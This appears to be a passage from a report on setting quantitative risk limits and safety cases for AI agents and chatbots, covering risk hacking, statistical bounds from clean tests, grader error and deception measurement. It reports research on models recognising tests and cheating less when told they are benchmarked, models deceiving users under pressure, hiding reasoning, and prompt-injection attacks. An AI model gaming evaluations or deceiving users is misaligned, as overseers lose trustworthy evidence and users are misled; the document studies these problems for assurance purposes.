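Gasiola and colleagues point out that when risk is measured as expected harm, a disaster can count as a minimal risk if it is improbable enough. They describe an alternative in which a regulator looks at severity first and estimates probabilities only for systems that could do severe harm.

Suppose one system has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of injuring 1,000 people, and another has a 50% chance per year of injuring two. Each has an expected harm of one injury a year. A regulator who first screens out systems that could injure fewer than 100 people will examine only the first system, while one who first screens out probabilities below 1% will examine only the second. If a system has to meet both thresholds to count as high-risk, neither system will be classified that way.

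Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act implicitly puts severity first. For example, it prohibits the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, because this severely interferes with people's rights. Probability matters later, when a provider argues that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk in practice. Severity-first assessment is still weaker than a hard limit, because Gasiola and colleagues would let a very low probability lower a system's risk classification even where the system interferes with the core of a fundamental right.

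The approach suits a safety case because a developer can often limit severity, for instance through permissions, before anyone knows how often the system fails. However, it can miss mild harm that happens often. Agent A never leaks more than 10 records at a time, so it would pass a severity threshold of 100 records, but it leaks about 60 records a year.

### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues' term "risk hacking" covers choices about probability as well as price. For example, a developer can choose which event's probability to use. Suppose the clinic's chatbot seriously misleads a patient in 1 in 100,000 conversations and holds 200,000 conversations a month. The probability that a given conversation seriously misleads a patient is 0.001%, but the clinic should expect about 24 such cases a year, so at least one is almost certain.

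A developer can also take advantage of missing data. On a strict frequentist view, which equates probability with observed frequency, a harm that does not appear in the data has a probability of zero, so the less data the developer collects, the easier it is to report no risk. A Bayesian analyst, who starts from a prior estimate and updates it, would give the same harm a probability above zero, but then the developer can choose a favourable prior.

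The choice of formula can matter just as much. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025), which uses value at risk and expected shortfall to choose between chains of AI agents, gives two formulas for expected shortfall and treats them as equal. The first averages the worst share of cases, and the second averages all losses at or above the value at risk. They give the same result when losses vary smoothly, but not when most months have no loss. Agent C's value at risk is 0, so the second formula averages every month and gives 3.6 instead of 72. Agent C would then pass a limit of 60.

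Limits that combine severity and probability have already gone wrong in banking. In January 2012, an investment unit at JPMorgan Chase exceeded its value-at-risk limit four days in a row. According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the unit then switched to a new model that immediately appeared to halve its value at risk. The bank soon found that it had implemented the new model incorrectly and returned to the old one. The unit's trades lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes the manipulation of risk models "to downplay risk". It also criticises the bank for not lowering the limit after adopting the new model, which left the unit room to take more risk.

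The subcommittee recommended investigating models that substantially lower a risk estimate. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it easier to spot an interpretation chosen for its convenient result. In a safety case, the developer could also fix the event, the statistic and the formula before seeing any results. If the developer later changes one, a reviewer could ask for the figure under both methods.

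### A separate limit for each harm

Nagaraj and Lee set limits without first adding different harms together. In their example, each session of a customer-service agent produces a harm vector with three entries: financial loss in dollars, a data-exposure index and a compliance-breach index. They then define an acceptance set, the set of all patterns of harm that the organisation is willing to accept. A pattern belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

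ES<sub>τₖ</sub>(X<sub>k</sub>) ≤ B<sub>k</sub> for every k

P(irreversible catastrophe) ≤ ε

The symbols have the following meanings:

- k is a kind of harm, such as financial loss or data exposure.
- X<sub>k</sub> is the amount of that harm in one session after safeguards have acted. It is uncertain in advance.
- τ<sub>k</sub> sets how far into the bad cases to look. At 0.99, the average covers the worst 1% of sessions.
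- ES is the expected shortfall, the average harm in those sessions.
- B<sub>k</sub> is the limit for harm k, in that harm's own unit.
- P is the probability of the event in brackets, for one session.
- ε (epsilon) is the highest probability of irreversible catastrophe that the organisation will tolerate.

Suppose the limits on expected shortfall are $2,500 for financial loss and 6 units for data exposure. An agent with expected shortfalls of $1,000 and 7 units fails, even though it is $1,500 under the financial limit. Checking an agent against separate limits doesn't require anyone to decide how many dollars one unit of data exposure is worth, whereas a limit on a weighted total would.

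Nagaraj and Lee assign each limit to a part of the organisation. The finance department owns the dollar limit, the security or privacy office owns the data limit, and the compliance department owns its own limit. Only a company-wide risk committee or the board may authorise trading one kind of harm for another. The board, the legal department or a regulator sets the hard limit on catastrophes, and nobody may trade that limit away. This makes it clear who must defend each number, but the customers whose data are at risk own none of the limits.

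### When one attack worsens everything

To estimate the expected amount of each harm, Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula for bad loans, in which a bank multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan it would lose and the amount owed. For an agent, the formula becomes:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful act × severity × reach

The probability of harm depends on how long the agent works without a check. If each of T steps has a probability h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful act is 1 − (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>. With h at 0.4% and 12 steps, this is 4.7%. With 24 steps it is 9.2%, slightly less than double, although Nagaraj and Lee say that doubling the steps more than doubles the risk.

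Severity is the size of the harm times the share that nobody can undo. To get that share, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the chance of detecting the act in time by the chance of then putting it right, and subtract the result from 1. Reach is the number of records, accounts or dollars that the act can affect. It should include those accessible through permissions that the agent rarely uses but that an attacker could exploit.

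Multiplying the averages of the three factors understates the average harm if the same event raises all of them. Suppose each factor is 1 in a normal session and 2 during an attack, and half of all sessions are under attack. Each factor averages 1.5, so multiplying the averages gives 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. But the harm is 1 in a normal session and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in an attacked one, so the true average is 4.5.

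An attacker could have this effect by hiding malicious instructions in a customer's message. The instructions make harmful acts more likely, the attacker may suppress the logs that would reveal those acts, and the agent may gain access to more accounts. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, with attacks in 3% of them. During an attack, the probability of a financially harmful act rose from 0.4% to 18% per step, the recoverable share of the harm fell from 85% to 25%, and reach grew 2.5-fold.

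Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, less than half the true figure of $1,775. Losses exceeded $373,084, the 99.9% value at risk, in only one session in a thousand. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% were under attack.

The parameters are illustrative, so none of these amounts describes a real agent. Nagaraj and Lee also built the link between the factors into the simulation, so it shows how large the error could be if attacks work this way, but it isn't evidence that they do. The factors can also be linked when there is no attacker. For example, a faulty software update might make an agent delete more files and also break the backups.

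Testing one factor at a time can miss limits that fail when several factors worsen together. Nagaraj and Lee started with safeguards that met every limit under normal conditions, then worsened the conditions. Increasing the agent's reach broke only the financial limit, and making catastrophic acts more likely broke only the hard limit. When they worsened all the factors moderately at once, every measure of harm rose to between 1.5 and 2.3 times its limit.

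### One agent under several limits

Whether the simulated agent meets the limit depends on the statistic used. Nagaraj and Lee chose a limit of $2,500 for financial harm. Without safeguards, the agent's expected loss is $1,775, which is below the limit, but its 99% value at risk is about $17,000 and its 99% expected shortfall is about $166,000. When Nagaraj and Lee strengthened human review and rollback together, value at risk eventually fell below $2,500, but expected shortfall levelled off above it.

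The difference comes from irreversible transfers with a median size of about $80,000. Review reduces them to well under 1% of sessions, so they no longer affect the 99% value at risk. But it can't reduce them below about 0.066% of sessions, which is 6.6% of the worst 1% of sessions. Even if every transfer were exactly $80,000, they would add about $5,300 to the expected shortfall, more than twice the limit.

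However, the agent would meet the hard limit, because Nagaraj and Lee set ε at 0.1% per session. At a million sessions a year, that allows 1,000 irreversible catastrophes, and the agent would cause about 660. To expect no more than one a year, the organisation would need an ε of one in a million.

In a second simulation, Nagaraj and Lee added the option of blocking a share of the catastrophic actions. Meeting the expected shortfall limit required blocking 99.15% of them, while the hard limit alone required only 90.37%. The hard limit, supposedly the stricter of the two, therefore made no difference, though they warn that other parameters could reverse this. A hard limit with ε above zero may still permit a great deal of harm, because "hard" means only that good results elsewhere can't offset a breach.

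### What a data limit of 6 means

The first simulation sets the limits for data exposure and compliance breaches at 6 each. The second lowers them to 2.5 and 2.8 and keeps the financial limit at $2,500. Readers can judge whether $2,500 is a large loss for a company in one session, but they can't tell whether a data exposure limit of 6 is lenient or 2.5 is strict, because Nagaraj and Lee don't define the data index.

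The organisation that uses the agent would have to define the index. If the index counts leaked records, a limit of 6 means that the worst 1% of sessions leak at most six records on average. An assessor could check that, but a shopping list and a psychiatric file would count equally. If the index gives the psychiatric file more weight, someone has to decide how many shopping lists it is worth, which brings back an exchange rate within a single entry. If the index is a severity level, its expected shortfall depends on arbitrary distances between levels.

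The organisation could split the entry into medical records, home addresses and so on, each with its own limit. That would avoid some of the weighting, but each limit would need its own justification and evidence.

Separate limits also imply a kind of exchange rate between harms once someone has to pay for safeguards. In the second simulation, loosening the data limit by one unit would reduce the cost of the cheapest acceptable safeguards by 0.48 cost units, compared with 0.30 for the compliance limit. The organisation is therefore paying 1.6 times as much to avoid the last unit of data exposure as to avoid the last unit of compliance breach. This ratio reflects the price of safeguards, not how bad the harms are, and it would change if human review became cheaper. Nagaraj and Lee would show such figures to the risk committee so that it could see what each limit costs. To decide whether the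 limits are set at the right level, the committee would still need to know how one unit of each index affects a customer.

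## What tests can show about how often a harm occurs

The leak probabilities of the charity's four agents were given, but a real developer has to estimate such probabilities from tests. For a rare harm, the tests will often find nothing. Finding no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate, but only under assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

### A limit from clean tests

Suppose the clinic tests its chatbot on n conversations and none of them contains a seriously misleading answer. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the clinic sets this probability to 5%:

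(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The clinic can therefore state 3/n as an upper limit at 95% confidence.

After 10,000 tests without the harm, the upper limit on its rate is 3 in 10,000. To show a rate below one in a million, the clinic would need about 3 million tests without the harm. Its patients would produce that many conversations in 15 months, at 200,000 a month. Checking them at one a minute would take one person 50,000 hours, or nearly thirty working years.

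A single failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. The developer may then fix the fault and start a new run, which is legitimate if the tests are new and the safety case also reports the old run. But a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit for a clean run still has a 5% chance of passing every test. A developer who tests 20 such systems should expect one to pass, and could report only that one.

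A reported rate of zero can't be turned into an upper limit without the number of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%, which is clearly a large improvement. Zero in 100 cases would rule out only rates above 3%, and zero in 10,000 would rule out rates above 0.03%.

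### Failures that the grader misses

Someone, or more often another AI model, has to decide whether each test counts as a failure. If this grader catches only a share s of the failures, the clinic sees failures at a rate of p × s instead of p. The limit of 3/n then applies to p × s, so the limit on p itself is

p ≈ 3/(ns)

With 10,000 clean tests and a grader that catches 60% of failures, the limit rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000.

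| Limit to be shown | Clean tests needed, perfect grader | Grader catches 60% | Grader catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 million | 15 million |

The clinic also has to estimate s, which it could do by planting 50 known failures among the transcripts and counting how many the grader finds. If the grader finds 30, the estimate is 60%, but the true share could plausibly be just under half, which would put the limit above 6 in 10,000. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones.

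Developers more often report how closely a grader agrees with human experts. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade chatbots' answers to teenagers with mental health problems. On 30 sampled answers, it agreed exactly with an expert 77% of the time. Most disagreements arose when the expert saw a meaning beyond the explicit wording. But agreement does not measure s. If 95% of answers are harmless, a grader that approves everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time and catches no failures.

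The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds failures to refuse, and the third also adds gibberish. Adding failures to refuse raised the rate for Google's Gemma by about 14 percentage points. Adding gibberish raised the rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS by about 6 points and hardly changed Gemma's. Picking the definition after seeing the results would be another form of risk hacking.

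### Tests that repeat one another

The 3/n rule assumes that each test adds new information. Suppose the clinic writes 100 scenarios with 100 variants each, and all the variants of a scenario pass or fail together. It then has 100 independent tests, not 10,000, and the limit is 3%. If the correlation between variants of a scenario is only 0.1, a standard correction divides 10,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 920 tests and a limit of about 0.33%.

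*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that a small set of questions accounted for the worst failures. All 34 models in the study got the worst question wrong, and 33 made a high-risk error on it. A clinic whose tests omitted that question would get a misleadingly low failure rate, and adding a second model to check the first would hardly help catch errors on that question.

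A model that passes a test once may fail it the next time, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in about 5.5% of runs even at the setting with the least randomness. Repeating a prompt helps find these intermittent failures, but new prompts are usually more useful for setting a limit on the average failure rate over all conversations.

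Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that an agent's correlated actions do not count as additional independent trials. An agent that takes 50 linked steps to handle one customer's complaint has completed one trial, not 50.

### Tests that differ from real use

A failure rate measured in tests applies to real use only if the tests are a random sample of that use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call this demanding even for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The tester has to know what users ask and how often, sample those requests accurately, reproduce the system's surroundings and judge every result correctly. Conditions must also stay the same afterwards, so the clinic would have to reconsider its limit after a software update or a change in its patients.

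Most test sets over-represent difficult requests. Yu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how common that type is in real chats. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. After the correction, the estimated failure rates are about 1 in 90,000 of all queries for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hateful or toxic requests, which widens the gap between them from about twofold to sixfold. The correction assumes that real requests of each type are as hard to handle as those in the test, which nobody has shown.

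OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates on its hardest tests don't represent ordinary traffic, because the company built the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly. Such tests probably overstate the everyday failure rate, but they can still miss kinds of failure that earlier models never had. OpenAI also writes in the card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

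An adversary can deliberately make test conditions differ from real use. Singh proves that if an attacker can behave harmlessly until a system is approved, and nobody checks the system afterwards, no clean assessment can set an upper limit on the harm that follows. A stricter test would not help, so the developer would have to keep monitoring the system or restrict what an attacker can reach.

### Models that recognise tests

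A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In each closed-source family, the newest model did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

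A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved more in some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites a study of open-weight models that found at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much more awareness than in earlier models but "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

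A newer model gives more cause for concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

If other tests hid failures to the same degree, they would reveal only about a fifth of them. This has the same effect as a grader with s = 0.2, so 10,000 tests with no observed failures would support an upper limit of 15 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. The version without the extra line was also a test, so the rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

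To correct a limit in this way, an assessor needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it is aware that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, finds little in the card on whether those choices became safer, or by how much. They could also have become less safe, since Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse if it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

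Training can make harmful behaviour harder to detect in tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that when OpenAI trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour in tests fell, but the models' awareness of their situation rose. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

Awareness of being tested probably undermines tests for extreme harm the most, because they tend to be contrived. Anthropic withheld the full results of a suite that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, murder and a frame-up, because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios and the rest of the suite consisted of variants of them (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment for a similar reason. If a model recognises every test of a harm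 and behaves well in all of them, s is zero for that harm, and the tests support no upper limit.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered failure rates so low that testing them directly would take far too long. Even with 1,000 copies running day and night, a billion hours of testing would take more than a century, and the 3/n rule requires three billion hours to show a rate of one failure per billion hours. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions outvote a faulty one. The combined failure rate can be calculated from the rates of the individual versions only if the versions fail independently,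 and showing that they do would take just as much testing.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if someone starts with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, and a system then runs for n hours without failure, they should give it only about an even chance of running another n hours without failure. On the same assumption, after 10,000 conversations without a failure, the clinic would have a 50% chance of no failures in the next 10,000 and a 9% chance of none in the next 100,000.

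To do better, the assessor needs some other reason to trust the system, which conservative Bayesian inference can combine with test results. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to give a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, and few people can defend such a complete prior. The conservative method instead updates every prior that fits the assessor's partial knowledge and takes the worst result, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains.

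Suppose all the assessor can defend is a probability θ that the system has no relevant faults. If there is a fault, it causes failures at an unknown rate q. After n clean tests, the probability of m more is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)<sup>n+m</sup>] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)<sup>n</sup>]

The assessor then finds the harm rate q that minimises the probability that the next 100,000 uses are clean. With θ at 95% and 10,000 clean tests, the worst q is about 2.4 in 100,000. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a much lower one would cause less harm afterwards. The probability of 100,000 more clean uses is therefore at least 96%, compared with 9% for someone who starts with no opinion.

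Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to argue that, with 95% prior confidence, n clean hours are good evidence for ten times as many. But most of the 96% comes from the prior. Someone who is 95% sure that a system has no faults already gives it at least a 95% chance of surviving any number of uses, so the 10,000 tests add little more than one percentage point. If θ is zero, the guaranteed probability is also zero, because the permitted priors include one under which the clean tests were pure luck.

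In aviation, prior confidence comes from examining how engineers designed and built the system. Bloomfield and Rushby think this isn't feasible for AI models, because developers train them on examples and nobody understands their inner workings well enough. They would instead surround the model with simpler components that engineers can examine, such as the charity's permission system.

The method also becomes less helpful when tests may be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, in that case, more tests without a failure can eventually lower an assessor's conservative confidence that the failure rate is below a limit. This is because a system with closely correlated tests would produce a very long run without failures even if its failure rate were slightly above the limit.

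### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in a 2022 paper of that name, adjusts a system until its average loss stays below a chosen level. It doesn't require a prior or any knowledge of how the model works. Suppose the clinic's chatbot gives each answer a confidence score and passes the patient to a nurse when the score is below a threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer false answers through but gives the nurse more work.

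The clinic takes n past conversations in which experts have marked the false answers. For each threshold, it counts the number k of conversations in which a false answer would have reached the patient. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate. With 999 conversations and α at 1%, up to nine false answers may get through. The method guarantees that the next conversation has at most a 1% chance of misleading the patient, provided that it comes from the same population as the sample.

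This guarantee is an average in two respects. It averages over all the samples the clinic might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold whose true rate is above 1%. It also averages over patients. The rate could be 0.5% for nine patients in ten and 5.5% for the other tenth, perhaps those who write in a second language.

With n marked conversations, the smallest α that the clinic can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in a million would still require about a million of them. The method can also handle losses of different sizes, but the user has to specify the largest possible loss in advance, so the method can't provide a ceiling on severity.

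### How confident the whole argument can be

The 95% confidence in the 3/n rule applies only if the rest of the argument is true. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the tests resemble real use, the grader works and the model behaves normally when tested. If the justification for the limit depends on these assumptions, more clean tests can't raise the assessor's confidence in it above 90%. The developer would then gain more from checking the assumptions than from running another million tests.

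The chance that a whole chain of claims is true also depends on how the claims are related. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of three safety layers that work with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. If nobody knows how their failures are related, the probability that all three work could be as low as 77%, which is 100% minus the three chances of failure. By the same reasoning, the probability that ten claims are all true, when each is 95% likely, could be as low as 50%, compared with 60% if they are independent. To guarantee at least 95% for the top-level claim, each of the ten would need to be 99.5% likely.

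Those percentages are often judgements. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to put numbers on an inability argument about cyberattacks. They found this difficult, but the attempt exposed weaknesses that the developer could fix. They also propose a way to decide which possible objections to investigate first. This seems a better use of such numbers than multiplying them into a single figure that looks like a measurement.

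### What a pass rate leaves out

Most safety benchmarks don't provide even the basic information needed to set an upper limit. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them in a survey that first appeared in January 2026. In 79%, the main or only result was a rate based on two possible outcomes, such as harmful or harmless. Most gave a single figure without a confidence interval. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. About two-thirds tested single exchanges, so they would miss harm that develops over a long conversation.

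A pass rate doesn't account for severity, so ten wrong answers about opening hours count the same as ten wrong answers about insulin doses. The failure rate also isn't an upper limit on how often harm occurs, because benchmark questions are rarely a random sample of real use and the true rate may be higher than the observed one.

Developers need to know much more than how often a model fails a test. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in one benchmark. To turn this rate into an expected cost, Yu and colleagues also had to estimate how common such requests are, how many queries the service handles, how often an infringement leads to legal action and how much a case costs. They estimated roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized service, but a few very expensive cases could raise that more than a hundredfold.

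Counting passes and failures can still support a limit such as the clinic's, which allows one privacy breach of level 3 or worse per 10,000 sessions. The clinic would need about 30,000 tests, drawn at random from real sessions and judged by a reliable grader, with no such breach in any of them. The severity of the worst possible breach would still depend on which records the chatbot can open.

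## Deception of users

Researchers disagree about which chatbot replies count as deception, even among replies that leave the user with the same false belief. Suppose a patient asks her clinic's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The combination is dangerous for her, but the chatbot replies that it has checked her record and found no problem. It may have opened another patient's record by mistake. It may have opened no record and claimed otherwise because patients like to hear it. Or its exact words may have been "your record lists no conflicts", which is true because her record is empty.

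### What counts as deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formal definition from Ward's earlier work. A speaker deceives a listener about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. The speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision.
2. The listener believes the statement, and it is false.
3. The speaker does not believe the statement.

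Nobody can directly observe an AI system's beliefs or intentions, so the definition is based on behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement is true, and would act differently if it had seen that it is false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, so that it would be willing to do something else if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

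Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time. It scores 2 points if nobody attacks it, plus 1 point for holding its ground when strong or retreating when weak. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, but sees only what the defender does. A weak defender that retreats gets attacked and scores 1. If it holds its ground, the attacker believes it is strong and stays away, and the defender scores 2. This bluff meets all three conditions. The attacker has a false belief. The defender would have retreated if it had known no attack was coming, so it held its ground to prevent one. And the defender doesn't believe it is strong.

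The third condition doesn't require the speaker to believe the opposite of the statement, so a chatbot that says whatever keeps patients happy, with no view on whether it is true, can deceive them. The chatbot that opened the wrong record believes what it says, so it has made an honest error. The reply about the empty record can count as deception because the definition concerns the patient's false belief that the combination is safe, which a true sentence can cause.

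Researchers can calculate what each player in a small game would have done in other circumstances, but for a language model they have to approximate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts a model under pressure to lie. To find out what the model believes, it then asks about the same fact three times without pressure. The model is lying if it changes its answer under pressure, and mistaken if it gives the same wrong answer throughout. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark has more than 1,500 examples of six kinds, including invented statistics and attempts to make a model stand by an earlier falsehood.

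*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia et al., 2026), a Microsoft paper on auditing AI systems, leaves intention out because a transcript doesn't reveal it. The method compares what the system conveyed with a fixed set of facts. A misrepresentation counts if correcting it would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides. Misleading omissions count too, so all three of the chatbot's replies would qualify. Anthropic's definition of honesty also excludes statements that are technically true but misleading, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

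A chatbot can change a user's mind without deceiving them, for example by giving a patient accurate figures that persuade her to get a flu jab. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons for a person to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. They treat deception as the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs.

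A limit on harm to patients should probably ignore intention, since a wrong dose puts the patient at the same risk either way. But the clinic has a reason to count deliberate deception separately, because better medical knowledge would correct an honest error but wouldn't stop a chatbot from withholding the right answer and giving a more welcome one.

### How often models deceive in tests

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on software tasks in English and Chinese. In half of the tasks, the user asked for something impossible, such as proof from a few days of testing that a program has no defects. A response counted as deceptive if the model recognised the problem in its written reasoning but presented the goal as achievable in its answer. If the model never noticed the problem, the response counted as an honest failure. In the other half of the tasks,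 the user openly asked for help deceiving someone else, for example by reporting a failed software release as a success. Some versions of the tasks added pressure, such as a threat of consequences for failing.

| Model | Deceives the user | Deceives the user under pressure | Helps the user deceive others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 55.0% | 44.2% |
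| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.8% | 60.8% | 56.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 71.7% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.0% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.8% | 96.7% | 90.8% |

The deception rate depends heavily on how deception is defined. Averaging the first and last columns, both without pressure, gives GPT-5.5 a "deception rate" of 23%, about nine times the rate at which it deceived its own user. Only 2% of responses to the impossible requests were honest failures.

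Pressure made GPT-5.5 far more deceptive. In one task, a user demanded proof that a system had no defects. Without pressure, the model explained that the tests couldn't prove this. Under pressure, it concluded that the system passed, but only after redefining "zero-defect launch" as a launch with no serious defects among those tested, a change that a busy manager could easily miss.

These rates apply to tasks that invite deception, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Each rate comes from only 120 responses, so by the 3/n rule even Claude's rate of zero can't support an upper limit below 2.5%, or 5% if the two language versions of a task always produce the same result. The method also may not work on newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. If a model recognised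 a problem but didn't mention it in its reasoning, Liu and colleagues' method would count its deception as an honest failure.

Fogliato and colleagues investigated how much a deception rate depends on how it is measured. They had three models each hold 120 conversations of up to six turns with a simulated user who, for example, relied on an answer or stated a false premise. Each model then judged all the transcripts. The table gives the share that each judge found free of deception.

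| Model tested | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 | Judged by Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

Claude is more deceptive than GPT-5.5 according to one judge and less deceptive according to the other two. On GPT-5.5's transcripts, the first two judges' totals differ by only two percentage points, but both judges flagged only 10 of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them flagged. A developer who wants a low deception rate could get one by choosing a lenient judge. Replacing the simulated user also changed the results, raising GPT-5.5's score from 82% to over 90%.

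A detailed definition can also produce false alarms. Each judge checked ten criteria, and a transcript counted as deceptive if it failed any of them. If a judge wrongly reports a failure on 2% of checks, and these errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%, of honest transcripts. GPT-5.5 also flagged 18% of its own transcripts. Those weren't necessarily all false alarms, but an audit like this can't support a limit of 3 in 10,000 unless the judge's error rate is far below 2%.

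A limit per conversation should also specify how long a conversation can be, because longer conversations may involve more deception. In *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulated long projects, models that needed more rounds to finish had higher deception rates, though they may simply have been worse at the tasks.

A developer with access to real conversations can estimate much lower rates. OpenAI estimated from the distribution of earlier conversations that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 4.7 violations per 10,000 outputs. Deception is harder to measure this way. A grader can usually recognise harassment from the transcript, but needs the system's logs to know whether the clinic's chatbot really checked a patient's record.

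### From a statement to a belief

Users don't act on false answers they ignore, so the harm from acting on false answers depends on how often users believe them. In four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that this rate depends on whether people later learn the truth. Participants answered puzzles about physics, probability, logic and general facts, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and could then change their answers. Some had an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, this assistant persuaded them 21% of the time. Without such feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an assistant that was always right.

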